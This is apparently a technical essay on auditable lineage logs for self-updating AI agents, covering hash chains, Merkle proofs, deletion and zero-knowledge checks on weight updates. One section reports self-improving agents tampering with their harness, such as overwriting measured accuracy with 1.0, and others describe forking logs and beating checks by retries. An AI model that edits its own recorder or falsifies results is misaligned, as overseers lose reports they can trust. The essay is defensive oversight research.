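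The abstraction function is also software, and can be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues had to correct theirs because it recognised approvals partly by the string "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Attackers can also exploit a careless choice of source. When a rule checked whether details such as a payee's name had appeared earlier in the record, one planted line of text defeated it on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it stopped the attack.

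Categories such as "health record" are harder to apply than tool names. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) turns a written privacy policy into a list that gives, for each type of data, the conditions for collecting it, the permitted purposes, the recipients and how long it may be kept. Several language models interpret the policy and vote on the result, and a separate program labels sensitive data while the agent runs. The care assistant also needs a classifier to decide whether "Dad fell again" is a health record. The log entry has to name that classifier and its version so that an overseer knows which one made the decision.

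### What to record for each kind of update

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the most detailed list of fields. It places an audit point wherever the harness moves state from one store to another, such as from a web page into the prompt or from a conversation into memory. Most fields are identifiers, labels and hashes, while the full text stays in a protected store.

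The log entry for a new memory should record the passages it came from, how far the agent should trust them, who wrote the memory and whether anything verified it. When the agent later merges several memories, the log should also list the memories it combined and those the new one replaces. Merging is risky because it can remove qualifications, for example by turning "The daughter thinks he may be allergic to penicillin" into "allergic to penicillin". Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which merging dropped the limits on a claim's use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

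They treat skills as a kind of memory, so a skill's log entry needs the same fields, plus any test results. A skill that passes its tests may still do something unsafe, so its source matters too.

For instructions, they would record a hash of each rule file when the harness loads it, and a map from each written rule to the mechanism that enforces it. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a similar check on the whole agent, which stores a hash of its approved definition and compares it with the running version at the start of every task. This shows that a prompt or tool has changed, but not what the change was.

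A rollback entry needs the identifiers of everything the operator restored, including the transcript, the memory and the model server's cache of the abandoned conversation. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a leftover cache altered a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The entry should also list any effects outside the system that happened before the rollback. A delegation entry should list the task, data and permissions that the agent passed to a helper, and what the helper returned. If the helper keeps learning, it is a fork and needs its own lineage.

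Their list has no audit point for weights, although retraining is the care assistant's most frequent update. The entry for a retraining has to identify the weights before and after, and the data used. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) shows how such before-and-after pairs can be used. Its test compares the changes that happened with the changes on record, and fails if either set includes a change that the other lacks. This catches updates that bypassed approval and recorded updates that never took place. The test matches only the operation and its target, so an edit that writes the wrong content to the right file would pass unless the record also commits to the content.

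Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half with deliberate faults. The full records identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 48.3% for records without the fields that link outputs to their sources and 16.7% for a log of tool calls. The records are meant to catch the kinds of faults tested, so real failures will probably be harder to trace. Each record takes little storage, with an average size of 524 bytes.

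### Deletion and rollback

Links between entries matter most when someone wants to remove something. Suppose Mr Okafor's family asks the company to delete his data. By now the line "Mr Okafor prefers mornings" has gone into a summary of regular clients, and the conversation it came from was used for training one night in April. A static log has three accurate entries for these events but doesn't show that they concern the same fact.

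If each entry records its parents, the operator can trace the fact from the conversation to the memory line, the summary and the April adapter. Every later adapter descends from that one, because each night's training starts from the previous night's weights. The operator cannot use the log to remove information about Mr Okafor from those weights, but could use it to find the last version from before the April training and retrain from there.

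Ding and colleagues describe another conflict, between deletion requests and the rule that nothing can be removed from an append-only log. Commitments ease this conflict because the operator can destroy the sealed text and its salt but leave the commitment in the log. Nobody can then open the commitment or guess its contents, which also means that investigators can't examine the text later.

Rollback requires links in the other direction, from each action to the state that influenced it. Without them, an operator who finds a poisoned note can delete it but cannot list the bookings it affected. Restoring an old state may also cause new harm. For example, the agent can send a payment twice unless the record shows that the first one went out.

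Researchers have studied retrieving and writing stored state more than auditing it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it. Only 88 deal with auditing, 72 with the authority behind stored state and 66 with forgetting, and none reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. The search deliberately favoured work on governance, so the imbalance in the wider literature may be larger.

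### One complete entry

The table shows the care assistant's entry for Tuesday's retraining. The operator keeps the committed values under seal.

| Field | Value | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Entry 412, with the hash of entry 411 | Plain | Fixes the order of entries |
| Date | Night of 9 June 2026 | Plain | The limits on size and rank apply per night |
| Kind and outcome | Adapter retrained; adopted | Plain | Determines which clauses apply |
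| Earlier attempts | One, which failed on size (entry 411) | Plain | Shows repeated tries |
| Policy | Version 3, with a hash of its text | Plain | A pass means little without the rule |
| Weights before and after | Monday's and Tuesday's adapters | Committed | Trade secrets, and possibly traces of personal data |
| Training data | List of conversations used | Committed | Personal, but necessary for deletion |
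| Health-record check | Pass; classifier version 2 | Plain | Shows the verdict and what applied the category |
| Messages removed by that check | 14 | Committed | Suggests how many families reported illness |
| Highest rank of any change | 8; pass | Plain | Says almost nothing about any family |
| Largest size of any change | Pass, and the exact number | Verdict plain, number committed | The number may vary with the day's messages |
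| Peak urgency | Pass; 72 | Verdict plain, number committed | The number reflects one family's emergency |
| Other urgency readings | 35 and the rest | Omitted | The maximum is sufficient for the cap |
| Activations | Billions of numbers | Omitted | No clause refers to them |
| Responsibility | Nightly training job; approval from the head of care | Role plain, name committed | The overseer needs the office first, and the person only in a dispute |
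| Way back | Monday's adapter, in storage for 90 days | Plain | Makes rollback possible |
| Signature and proofs | The recorder's signature; proofs of the verdicts | Plain | Lets an outsider check the entry |

In September the company lowers the urgency cap from 80 to 70 and wants to know how often the assistant would have broken the new rule over the summer. The committed score of 72 helps here because the operator can open the commitment or prove that the score is above 70, whereas a "pass" could mean any score up to 80. But the company cannot find out how long the score stayed above 70, because the recorder has already discarded the readings and, as Nian and colleagues note, no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace.

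## How can an overseer know that the log is complete and unaltered?

Entry 411 of the scheduling assistant's log records that the first attempt at Tuesday's retraining failed the size check. Suppose an investigation into a missed fall begins in September, and a manager at the home-care company wants to hide the failed attempt. He could delete the entry or change "fail" to "pass". The overseer needs to be able to tell whether the log she reads in September is the one the recorder wrote in June. She also needs to know whether the recorder wrote everything down, which is much harder to establish.

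### Linking the entries

Entry 412 contains the hash of entry 411, which contains the hash of entry 410, and so on back to the first. This arrangement is a *hash chain*. If e(i) is the content of entry i, its hash is

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)).

If the manager changes entry 411, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 412. He can repair the mismatch by rewriting entry 412, but that changes the hash of 412, so he has to rewrite 413, and then every entry up to the newest. If he also controls the recorder's signing key, a computer can rewrite a few hundred entries this way in well under a second.

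A manager who alters the log gets caught only if someone else holds a hash that he can't change. Suppose the overseer noted the newest hash at the end of August. That hash fixes every entry up to that date, because to change one undetected, the manager would need a different history with the same hash. She only has to guard those 32 bytes instead of the whole log. If only the company holds the hash, she still has to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs in general. Operators who run such a log on their own systems may make tampering evident, but others still have to trust them.

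Long chains are also slow to check. An overseer can quickly download and check all 412 entries of this log, but a company might keep one log for thousands of agents. To confirm that an old entry leads to the newest hash, she needs data from every entry in between. According to Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, checking a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

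### Short proofs from a tree

A *Merkle tree* shortens the check. For a log of eight entries, the keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, those four in pairs to get two, and the last two together to get a single hash, the *root*. Changing any entry changes the root.

To show that entry 6 is in the log, the keeper sends the overseer the entry and the hashes for entry 5, entries 7–8 and entries 1–4. The overseer hashes entry 6 and combines the result with the hash for entry 5 to get the hash for entries 5–6. She combines that with the hash for 7–8 to get the hash for 5–8, then combines that with the hash for 1–4 to get the root. If this root matches the one she already holds, entry 6 is in the log, unaltered and in that position.

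An *inclusion proof* shows that a given entry is in the log. It takes one hash for each level of the log's Merkle tree, so doubling the log's length adds only one hash. For a million entries, the proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The overseer sees only entry 6. The other hashes reveal nothing about the other entries if those entries contain salted commitments, as entry 412 does.

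An inclusion proof for today's log doesn't show that everything in last month's log is still there. For this the keeper supplies a *consistency proof*, which shows that an old log is the beginning of a new one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) works through a log that grows from 7 entries to 13. The overseer holds both roots, and the keeper sends her six hashes, which cover entries 1–4, entries 5–6, entry 7, entry 8, entries 9–12 and entry 13. The first three combine into the old root:

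old root = H( h(1–4), H( h(5–6), h(7) ) )

All six combine into the new one:

new root = H( H( h(1–4), H( h(5–6), H( h(7), h(8) ) ) ), H( h(9–12), h(13) ) )

If both results match, both roots cover the same seven entries. The overseer has checked this without seeing any entries and can now replace the old root with the new one. In this design, a consistency proof contains at most about three hashes per level, which is under 2 KB for a million entries.

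Crosby and Wallach call their version a *history tree*. They tested it on 80 million events, made by replaying a trace from their department's servers 20 times. It added 1,750 events per second on one processor core. Producing digital signatures took most of the time, and Crosby and Wallach estimated that the rate would rise to 10,500 if other hardware did this. Inclusion proofs for events anywhere in the log averaged 3,100 bytes. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events, which were still in memory, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the disk. Even the slowest of these speeds would be enough for a lineage log. At 1,750 entries per second, one core could log two updates a day for about 75 million assistants.

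The overseer can also use the tree to check that a list of search results is complete. Suppose the keeper marks every entry that contains a failed check and every branch above such an entry, and includes the marks in the hashes. When the overseer asks for all failed attempts since June, she gets those entries, plus a hash and a mark for each branch the keeper left out. If an omitted branch is marked, she knows the keeper has withheld an entry. Crosby and Wallach assume that entries have the correct marks when added, so the method would not find a failure that the recorder had labelled a pass.

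All these proofs depend on the hash function. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to produce two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash. A company that wants to use its log as evidence for decades has to hash it again with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

### Keys that change after every entry

If an intruder takes over the recorder's machine on Thursday night and finds an ordinary fixed key, he could rewrite the whole week's log and authenticate every new entry.

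Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, prevent this by changing the key after every entry. The recorder starts with a secret key A(0), which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry j it uses the current key A(j) to compute a tag on the chain's latest hash, and nobody without that key can produce the tag. It then computes the next key,

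A(j+1) = H(A(j)),

and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds Thursday's key can't work out Wednesday's. The trusted machine still has A(0), from which it can derive every later key and check every tag. The intruder can delete Wednesday's entries but can't write replacements, so the gap shows when the trusted machine next checks the log.

The recorder can also encrypt each entry with a key derived from A(j), which stops the intruder from reading earlier entries. The trusted machine can give an auditor the encryption key for one entry without letting her alter that entry or read the others.

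The cryptographers Bellare and Yee formally defined this protection for entries written before a break-in and called it *forward integrity*. It does not protect later entries. Schneier and Kelsey state that once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever he wants. They also note that a recorder with a reliable connection could send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. Their method is for recorders that can't do this all the time, and the more often the two machines are in contact, the fewer entries are at risk.

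Forward integrity also depends on the recorder being honest until the break-in. That is reasonable to assume when the threat is an intruder, but not when it is the manager. If the company kept a copy of A(0), he could recompute every key and forge any entry. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the keeper may be dishonest from the start, and they rely on outsiders to check it. This is the safer assumption for a lineage log, since the operator may have something to hide.

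### Two logs for two readers

A dishonest keeper can deceive an overseer without rewriting anything. From 9 June onwards, the company could keep two logs, one with the failed attempt for its engineers and one without it for the regulator. Each would have a valid chain and pass every consistency check, so nobody could find the fraud by examining only one of them.

Somebody has to compare the roots that different readers received to detect whether the company is showing them different logs. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that this deception is hard to keep up, because each reader expects every new log to extend the last one she saw. The company has to maintain the false version forever and never send a reader the wrong one. If the company signs its roots, two different signed roots for the same number of entries are evidence of cheating that it could disown only by claiming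 that someone had broken into its systems.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, readers pass each signed root to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Alternatively, independent parties called *witnesses* can check each new root against the last and countersign it, so that readers can reject any root with too few countersignatures. A witness needs only roots and consistency proofs, so it learns nothing about the families or the adapter. The keeper can also publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

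In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a system that records an agent's actions in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events, and publishes a root for each batch on a blockchain. To measure how much each layer contributes, they edited, deleted, reordered and forked events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught every reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, because the final event has no successor whose hash could expose a change. Adding the trees caught the remaining edit and deletion. Neither the chain nor the trees caught any of the forks, but comparing the forked logs with the published roots exposed all ten.

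Recording an event took a median of only about 48 microseconds, and the group estimates that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. The group considers a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. A home-care company with a known regulator could use ordinary witnesses instead.

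Most events in these tests were synthetic, and only 38 came from real agent runs. The tests also did not compare the blockchain with cheaper ways to publish a root. An operator can delay publication, which leaves more time to rewrite recent events before a published root makes changes detectable. The design explicitly does not aim to ensure that the log is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, neither the trees nor the blockchain will show that it is missing.

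In *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) propose a design for chains of agents that call one another. Each agent signs its actions and adds them to a Merkle log, which issues signed roots. For one or more such logs, a separate proof server checks that entries are present and that earlier entries have not been altered. It then signs a compact package that an outsider can verify without the full history. The paper's example comes from FedRAMP, the US government's security approval process for cloud services, and includes human approvals in the log alongside the agents' work. The researchers did not build the design or measure its speed or reliability. The agents also write their own entries, and a signature shows only which agent submitted an entry, not whether the entry is true.

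### Deletion from a log that must not change

If a log entry contained the words "Mr Okafor prefers mornings", deleting them at his family's request would change the entry's hash and every later one, just as tampering by the manager would. If the entry contains only a commitment to those words, the operator can destroy the words and their salt without breaking any of the proofs, because the hashes in the chain and the tree depend only on the commitment. *Mandato* (2026), another design for logging agents' actions, commits to sensitive values this way so that an operator can disclose them later without keeping personal data in bulk in the log.

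Shortcuts in the cryptography can make deletion ineffective. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's details under a separate key, so that an operator can reveal selected events to an auditor. The system computes these keys from one key for the whole batch. As they point out, destroying a single event's key achieves nothing because the operator can compute it again. The same would be true of salts derived from a master secret. Their log also keeps a hash of each event's unencrypted details and doesn't appear to salt it, so easily guessed details would remain exposed even if the operator destroyed every key.

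Even after a careful deletion, the date and kind of update stay in the log in plain text, and a link to a particular conversation may be enough to identify the family. The overseer also cannot verify that the operator destroyed every copy of the salt. The manager might also get rid of the salt for an embarrassing memory and falsely blame a deletion request. To make this harder, the recorder can log each deletion, along with the affected commitment and the person who authorised the deletion.

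An operator may also want to delete whole entries when they are old. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the keeper can replace a branch of the tree with its hash and use the marks on the branch to show that it contained no entries the agreed rule required keeping. In one trial, they removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree's nodes. The keeper can no longer produce proofs for versions of the log that ended in a deleted section, so auditors have to finish checking those versions before the deletion.

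Passwords and other secrets should never get into the record. NovaFabric, a system for recording agent runs, scans for them and masks, hashes or drops each one it finds. It then produces a *redaction attestation*, a hash-chained statement of what it removed and where, so an auditor can confirm that the redaction took place without learning the secret. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes in *NovaFabric* that the attestation covers only what the scanner found. In the first evaluation, only one scenario contained a planted secret, and it stayed in the record in all ten runs because the scanner didn't support its format. With a corrected test set and a repaired scanner, the system removed all 14 types of credential planted in the data and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged. A similar scanner for health records would probably miss more, because passwords and access keys have recognisable formats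 that private details in ordinary sentences, such as "Dad fell again", lack.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Every method so far protects an entry only after it reaches the log. The chain will preserve a false entry, such as a "pass" for an update that broke the size limit, and it cannot protect an entry that the recorder never wrote.

NovaFabric's evaluation shows how easily a log can be incomplete without any bad intent. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested: altering a field, removing the seal and changing the timestamp. But in an earlier build, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, even though capture appeared to succeed and gave no error message. During a separate large-scale test, a server returned a success code for 41,774 uploads but wrote no rows to its database.

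After repairs to the capture software, the runs contained on average 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario required. The missing kinds include some that NovaFabric cannot capture, so this does not mean that 35% of events were lost. When one run started another, the stored record of the second did not identify the first. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier claim that the system had linked all 20 such runs, because the query behind it had failed. A lineage log with the same defect would show a forked assistant with no ancestor.

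An overseer can find a missing entry only by comparing the log with a record that someone else wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window under an employee's name, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. But the server that issues permissions, whose log is complete for the period, has no approval that covers it. Under the firm's written policy, that one email contradicts its claim, although the agent's log looked fine by itself. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log with a valid approval. If the gateway's log were missing, the auditor couldn't decide whether the claim was true, however well the firm had signed and chained the agent's log.

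*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify that a log is complete and unaltered without trusting the operator. Zhao's reasoning implies that the log and its checkpoints can establish this only for entries that reached the log.

For the scheduling assistant, the independent records would come from the systems an update has to pass through. The training cluster has a list of jobs, and the server that answers families can hash the adapter it loads each morning. The overseer can then run the two-way comparison from *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* to find jobs without a log entry and log entries without a job.

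Omissions are easier to detect in a lineage log than in a log of actions. Someone can omit a booking without disturbing the entries around it, but each retraining entry commits to the weights before and after the change. If each night's entry starts with the commitment that ended the previous night's, an omitted night leaves a break in the sequence. The company could still cheat without breaking the sequence by recording two nights' training as one update, or by loading an unapproved adapter at nine in the morning and restoring the approved one at five. The overseer could catch the adapter swap by comparing the log with the server's own record of what it loaded, provided that the company can't edit that record too.

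### When the agent can edit the recorder

Besides outside people with a motive to falsify the log, a self-improving agent can itself alter the software that produces it. The agent's harness contains the code that runs and scores each new version, determines whether to keep it and saves the result. An agent allowed to rewrite its harness to perform better could also rewrite the code that reports its performance. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) calls this *harness tampering*.

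They classify each case by the part of the harness it affects and the obligation it violates. The parts are execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation, which passes versions and records on to later rounds. Recording covers code that creates or updates records of versions, results or decisions. In their main example, an agent makes a large, mostly harmless change, but two of its lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. This is tampering in recording, and it violates the obligation that a record must match what it describes. A hash chain would not detect it, because the accuracy was already false when the program saved it.

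Wang and colleagues built a test set with known answers to measure how well AI models can detect such edits. They had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into real harness changes from three self-improving systems. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to have the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. The test set had 1,765 examples for judging a given edit and 1,801 for finding the bad lines in a whole change.

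The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, judged 90.4% of the given edits correctly, where guessing would get about half. It was much worse at explaining its judgements, identifying the affected part of the harness in 47.6% of the tampered edits and the violated obligation in 49.5%. Finding the bad lines without a hint was also harder. GPT 5.6 Sol found the most, 86.7%, but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless counterparts. Models like these could usefully screen changes to a harness, but a person would still have to work out what was wrong with the changes they flagged.

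Wang and colleagues then used a cheaper auditor, GPT 5.6 Luna, to examine published runs from five systems. Four of them improve their own design, and the fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated researcher that changes its workspace.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding |
|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| ADAS | 84.6% |

These figures are a model's judgements, and the group checked only a sample by hand. In the seeded tests, Luna missed a quarter of the tampered edits and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The 6.3% is per edit, but the table counts rounds, which can contain many edits. If a clean round had ten edits as tricky as the harmless test examples, and the errors were independent, Luna would wrongly flag about 48% of such rounds. Ordinary edits are probably easier to judge, so the true false-alarm rate should be lower,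 but the highest figures in the table may still be well above the real ones. The definition of tampering also doesn't require intent, so an honest bug that saves the wrong score counts as a finding.

In DGM, about 50 of the 166 findings (30%) were in recording, so changes to record-keeping code were common in at least one system. In both DGM and HyperAgents, some findings that appeared in the first ten rounds were still active in the final agent, 80 to 100 rounds later. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 findings in DGM's final best agents and 5.2 in HyperAgents'. If one of these edits altered the recorder, the altered version would produce every later entry, and an overseer would have no reason to doubt any of them.

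For this reason the recorder has to be outside the agent's control. The scheduling assistant should not be able to change the recorder's code, read its signing key or decide which updates it sees. The recorder should read the old and new adapters from storage and measure the change itself, because the assistant's report may be wrong. If the server refuses to load an adapter that has no log entry, the assistant can't use an unrecorded update. People will sometimes need to update the recorder too. Someone other than the assistant should approve that change, and the old recorder should log it before the new one takes over.

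The company would still control all of this, and the manager works for the company. Witnesses who hold the roots can stop him from changing June's entries in September, but they can't tell whether the recorder recorded everything accurately in June. Protected hardware could attest that the approved program was running, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest for their own recorder. That would make it harder for the manager to replace the program with one that leaves out failed attempts.

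## How can an update be shown to obey a limit without revealing it?

Entry 412 of the scheduling assistant's log lists the highest rank of Tuesday's change as 8 and marks the change as a pass. An overseer who doubts the recorder's measurement could ask for both adapters and compute the rank herself, but the operator wants to keep them secret. A zero-knowledge proof attached to the entry lets her check the verdict against the entry's two commitments without seeing either adapter.

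Shang and colleagues, whose limits on size and rank the assistant's policy borrows, designed proofs of this kind. The provider of the original model W₀ publishes a commitment C₀ to it, and the untrusted fine-tuner publishes a commitment C* to the new model W*. The fine-tuner then proves this statement:

The fine-tuner knows weights W₀ and W* and salts r₀ and r* such that Com(W₀, r₀) = C₀, Com(W*, r*) = C*, and the difference Δ = W* − W₀ is an allowed change.

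The assistant's Monday weights are W₀, and its Tuesday weights are W*. The statement concerns only the difference between the two versions, so showing that the update obeyed the ban on health records in the training data requires another kind of proof, about how the training was done.

A salted hash of the weight file is a poor basis for this proof, because the operator would have to prove every step of the hash computation. It is easier to use commitments that support arithmetic. A *Pedersen commitment* to a whole number x with salt r is

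C = g^x · h^r

where g and h are fixed elements of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to undo exponentiation. Suppose that the operator commits to a weight of 5 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday. The overseer can divide Tuesday's commitment by Monday's, and the result is a commitment to the change, 2, although she knows neither the weights nor the change. Every clause of the policy has to refer to the same commitments. Otherwise the operator could prove the size of one adapter and the rank of another.

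### A random check for each limit

One matrix in the assistant's model has 16.8 million entries, and a proof that handled each one separately would be very long. Shang and colleagues instead have the prover commit to its claim and then answer a random question about it. They do this for limits on the number of weights that changed, the rank of the change, and the size of the change.

The simplest check is the one on the number of changed weights. The prover commits to a list of claimed changes, of which at most k are nonzero. The verifier then picks a random multiplier for every weight in the model. The prover multiplies each weight's actual change by its multiplier, adds up the results, and shows that the claimed changes give the same total. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime q, so numbers wrap round to zero when they reach q.

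If the prover leaves one changed weight off the list, the totals agree only if that weight's multiplier cancels the discrepancy. Just one of the q possible multipliers does, so the chance of picking it is negligible when q is a 256-bit prime. The prover also commits to a list of ones and zeros marking which weights changed, and proves that this list contains at most k ones. The verifier learns neither which weights changed nor by how much. This limit suits methods that edit a few rows of a matrix. The assistant's adapter changes nearly every entry a little, so its policy doesn't include such a limit.

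For rank, the prover turns a matrix into a polynomial by using its entries as coefficients. Take a change with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6). Its polynomial is

2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

The polynomial factors because the matrix has rank 1, with a second row one and a half times its first. In general, a change has rank at most 8 exactly when its polynomial is a sum of eight products, each a polynomial in X times a polynomial in Y. The prover commits to the eight pairs of polynomials, the verifier picks a random point (x, y), and the prover shows that the change's polynomial and the sum of products have the same value there.

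If the 6 were a 7, the matrix would have rank 2, and a prover who still claimed the factors above would be wrong. The two sides would differ by XY, which is zero only if x or y is zero, so a check at a random point would almost certainly expose the false claim. More generally, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials whose difference has degree at most D agree at a random point with probability at most D/q. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, D is 8,190, and with a 256-bit prime the chance that a false claim passes is below 2^−243.

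The prover has to commit to its factors before it knows the point, because it could easily find factors that fit at one known point. But an overseer may not be available to choose the point when the assistant retrains. The standard solution, which Shang and colleagues use, is the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover hashes its commitments and uses the result as the point, in place of a random challenge from the overseer. Changing a commitment changes the point, and the overseer can recompute the hash months later.

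As the paper describes it, the rank check reveals slightly more than whether the update passed. The prover opens the value of the weights' own polynomial at the random point. Anyone with a candidate set of weights, such as a stolen adapter, can compute the same value and confirm that the operator is using those weights. An unsalted hash has the same weakness. Nobody could rebuild an adapter from one such number, but the check isn't fully zero-knowledge. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) avoids a similar leak by adding random masks to the hidden numbers before running the part of the proof that exposes anything.

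For size, the prover attaches a random plus or minus sign to each weight's change and adds everything up:

z = ±Δ₁ ± Δ₂ ± … ± Δₙ

This sum is called a *random projection*. If the change is small, the sum is usually small too. The prover computes m of these sums with fresh signs each time, commits to them, and proves that each lies between −τ and τ. The threshold is

τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ))

where ε is the limit on size and δ is the chance of error that the verifier will tolerate.

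### The test on GPT-2

Shang and colleagues tested their proofs on a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with its weights divided into 73 blocks. The complete proof took 6.2 minutes to produce, short enough for a home-care company to run easily every night, and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. It was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the raw difference between the original and fine-tuned models.

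The reported verification time of 10.5 milliseconds for 73 blocks, or about 0.14 milliseconds each, is probably too low, because the prototype only simulates the commitments. Another version of the paper reports 5 milliseconds to verify the rank of a single block and 14 to verify its size. At those speeds, 73 blocks would take about 0.4 to 1 second, which is still fast enough for a log with two entries a day.

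With real commitments, it would also matter who sets them up. The rank proofs use KZG commitments, which rely on public parameters that someone generates from a secret number. Whoever keeps that number can open commitments to false values. If the home-care company generated the parameters alone, the manager could forge any rank, so an outside party would have to take part. Shang and colleagues mention alternatives that need no secret but have longer proofs and slower verification.

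### An inequality the wrong way round

The proof of size has a more serious problem, which is that it doesn't establish what the paper claims. The argument starts from a correct lemma about random signs. For a change of size ‖Δ‖,

Pr(|z| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−τ² / 2‖Δ‖²).

In words, a projection much larger than the change itself is unlikely. This guarantees that honest updates pass. To show that oversized updates fail, one needs the opposite kind of fact, that a large change is unlikely to produce a small projection. The paper's appendix gets this by turning the lemma round:

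Pr(|z| > τ) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−τ² / 2‖Δ‖²).

The reversed version of the lemma does not follow, and it is false. With the paper's settings of m = 40 and δ = 0.005, the threshold is 4.4ε. By the lemma, an honest update of size exactly ε exceeds this threshold on at most 0.0125% of projections. If the reversed version were true, the same update would exceed it on at least 99.98% of projections, so almost every honest update at the limit would fail.

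The test's result also depends on how the change is spread across the weights. If the whole change is in one weight, the sum has only one term, and each projection equals plus or minus the size of the change. Any change up to 4.4ε then passes, however many times the prover repeats the test, although the paper's theorem puts the limit at about 1.35ε. The rank clause wouldn't catch a change to one weight either, because it has rank 1.

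If the change is spread evenly over many weights, the projections follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the size of the change. For a change of 1.5ε, the threshold is 2.93 standard deviations out, and a single projection exceeds it about 0.34% of the time. Over 40 projections, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0034)^40 ≈ 13%.

The paper reports that its test detected such changes 99.6% of the time. Its own lemma rules out that rate for a change of any shape, because it caps the chance of detection at 2.7% per projection, and therefore at about 67% over 40 projections. The reversed inequality also contradicts a proven theorem. *Proof of Tomaszewski's Conjecture on Randomly Signed Sums* (2020) shows that a randomly signed sum stays within the size of the original list of numbers at least half the time. A change of size 1.5ε must therefore give a projection of 1.5ε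 or less at least half the time, but the reversed inequality puts at least 97% of projections above 4.4ε.

A lower threshold would not fix the test. The threshold has to be at least 3.8ε to pass 99.5% of evenly spread changes of size ε, and that would still allow a change of 3.8ε to one weight. The error is in the paper's second version, and no correction seems to have been published.

Following the paper's other advice would widen the gap. One version recommends setting ε at two to three times the size of ordinary updates. At three times, a change to a single weight could be 13 times as large as a normal night's training and still pass.

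### Adding up the squares

The fix is to add up the squares of the projections instead of looking at the largest. Suppose only two weights change, by a and b. Apart from its overall sign, the projection is either a + b or a − b, and the average of the two squares is a² + b² because the cross terms cancel. For any number of weights, the average squared projection equals the squared size of the change, whether the change is in one weight or spread across millions.

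*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on this principle for federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. The server has to reject oversized updates without seeing them, which is very close to the overseer's problem. The test uses multipliers drawn from a normal distribution instead of random signs. For every possible change, the sum of k squared projections, divided by the squared size of the change, then follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom.

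The table compares the two methods for 40 projections. The threshold for the sum of squares is set so that an update exactly at the limit fails 0.5% of the time.

| True size of the change | Caught by largest projection, spread evenly | Caught by largest projection, in one weight | Caught by sum of squares, any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5ε | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| 2ε | 68% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 3ε | 99.8% | 0% | over 99.9% |
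| 4.5ε | over 99.9% | 100% | over 99.9% |

Forty projections are still too few for a log. If a forbidden change has even a 0.5% chance of passing, a cheating operator can keep committing to it with new salts, each of which produces a new Fiat–Shamir challenge, until one attempt passes. This takes about 200 tries on average, and the operator can make them all in private. Zhu and colleagues use at least 1,000 projections and set the threshold so that an honest update fails with a probability of 2^−128. An update at 1.2 times the limit will then probably pass, but one at 1.4 times the limit will almost certainly fail. They calculate that a cheating operator who chooses the best size to risk gains an average of 24% over the limit with 1,000 projections and 8% with 9,000.

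A dishonest verifier who picked the multipliers could choose 1 for the first weight and 0 for the others, and so learn roughly how much that weight changed. In this system, everyone derives the multipliers from a hash of the server's random number and the participants' public keys, so nobody can control them. For the assistant, the overseer could publish a random number each morning, after the night's commitments are logged, and both sides could hash it with those commitments. This would give the operator one try per night instead of hundreds.

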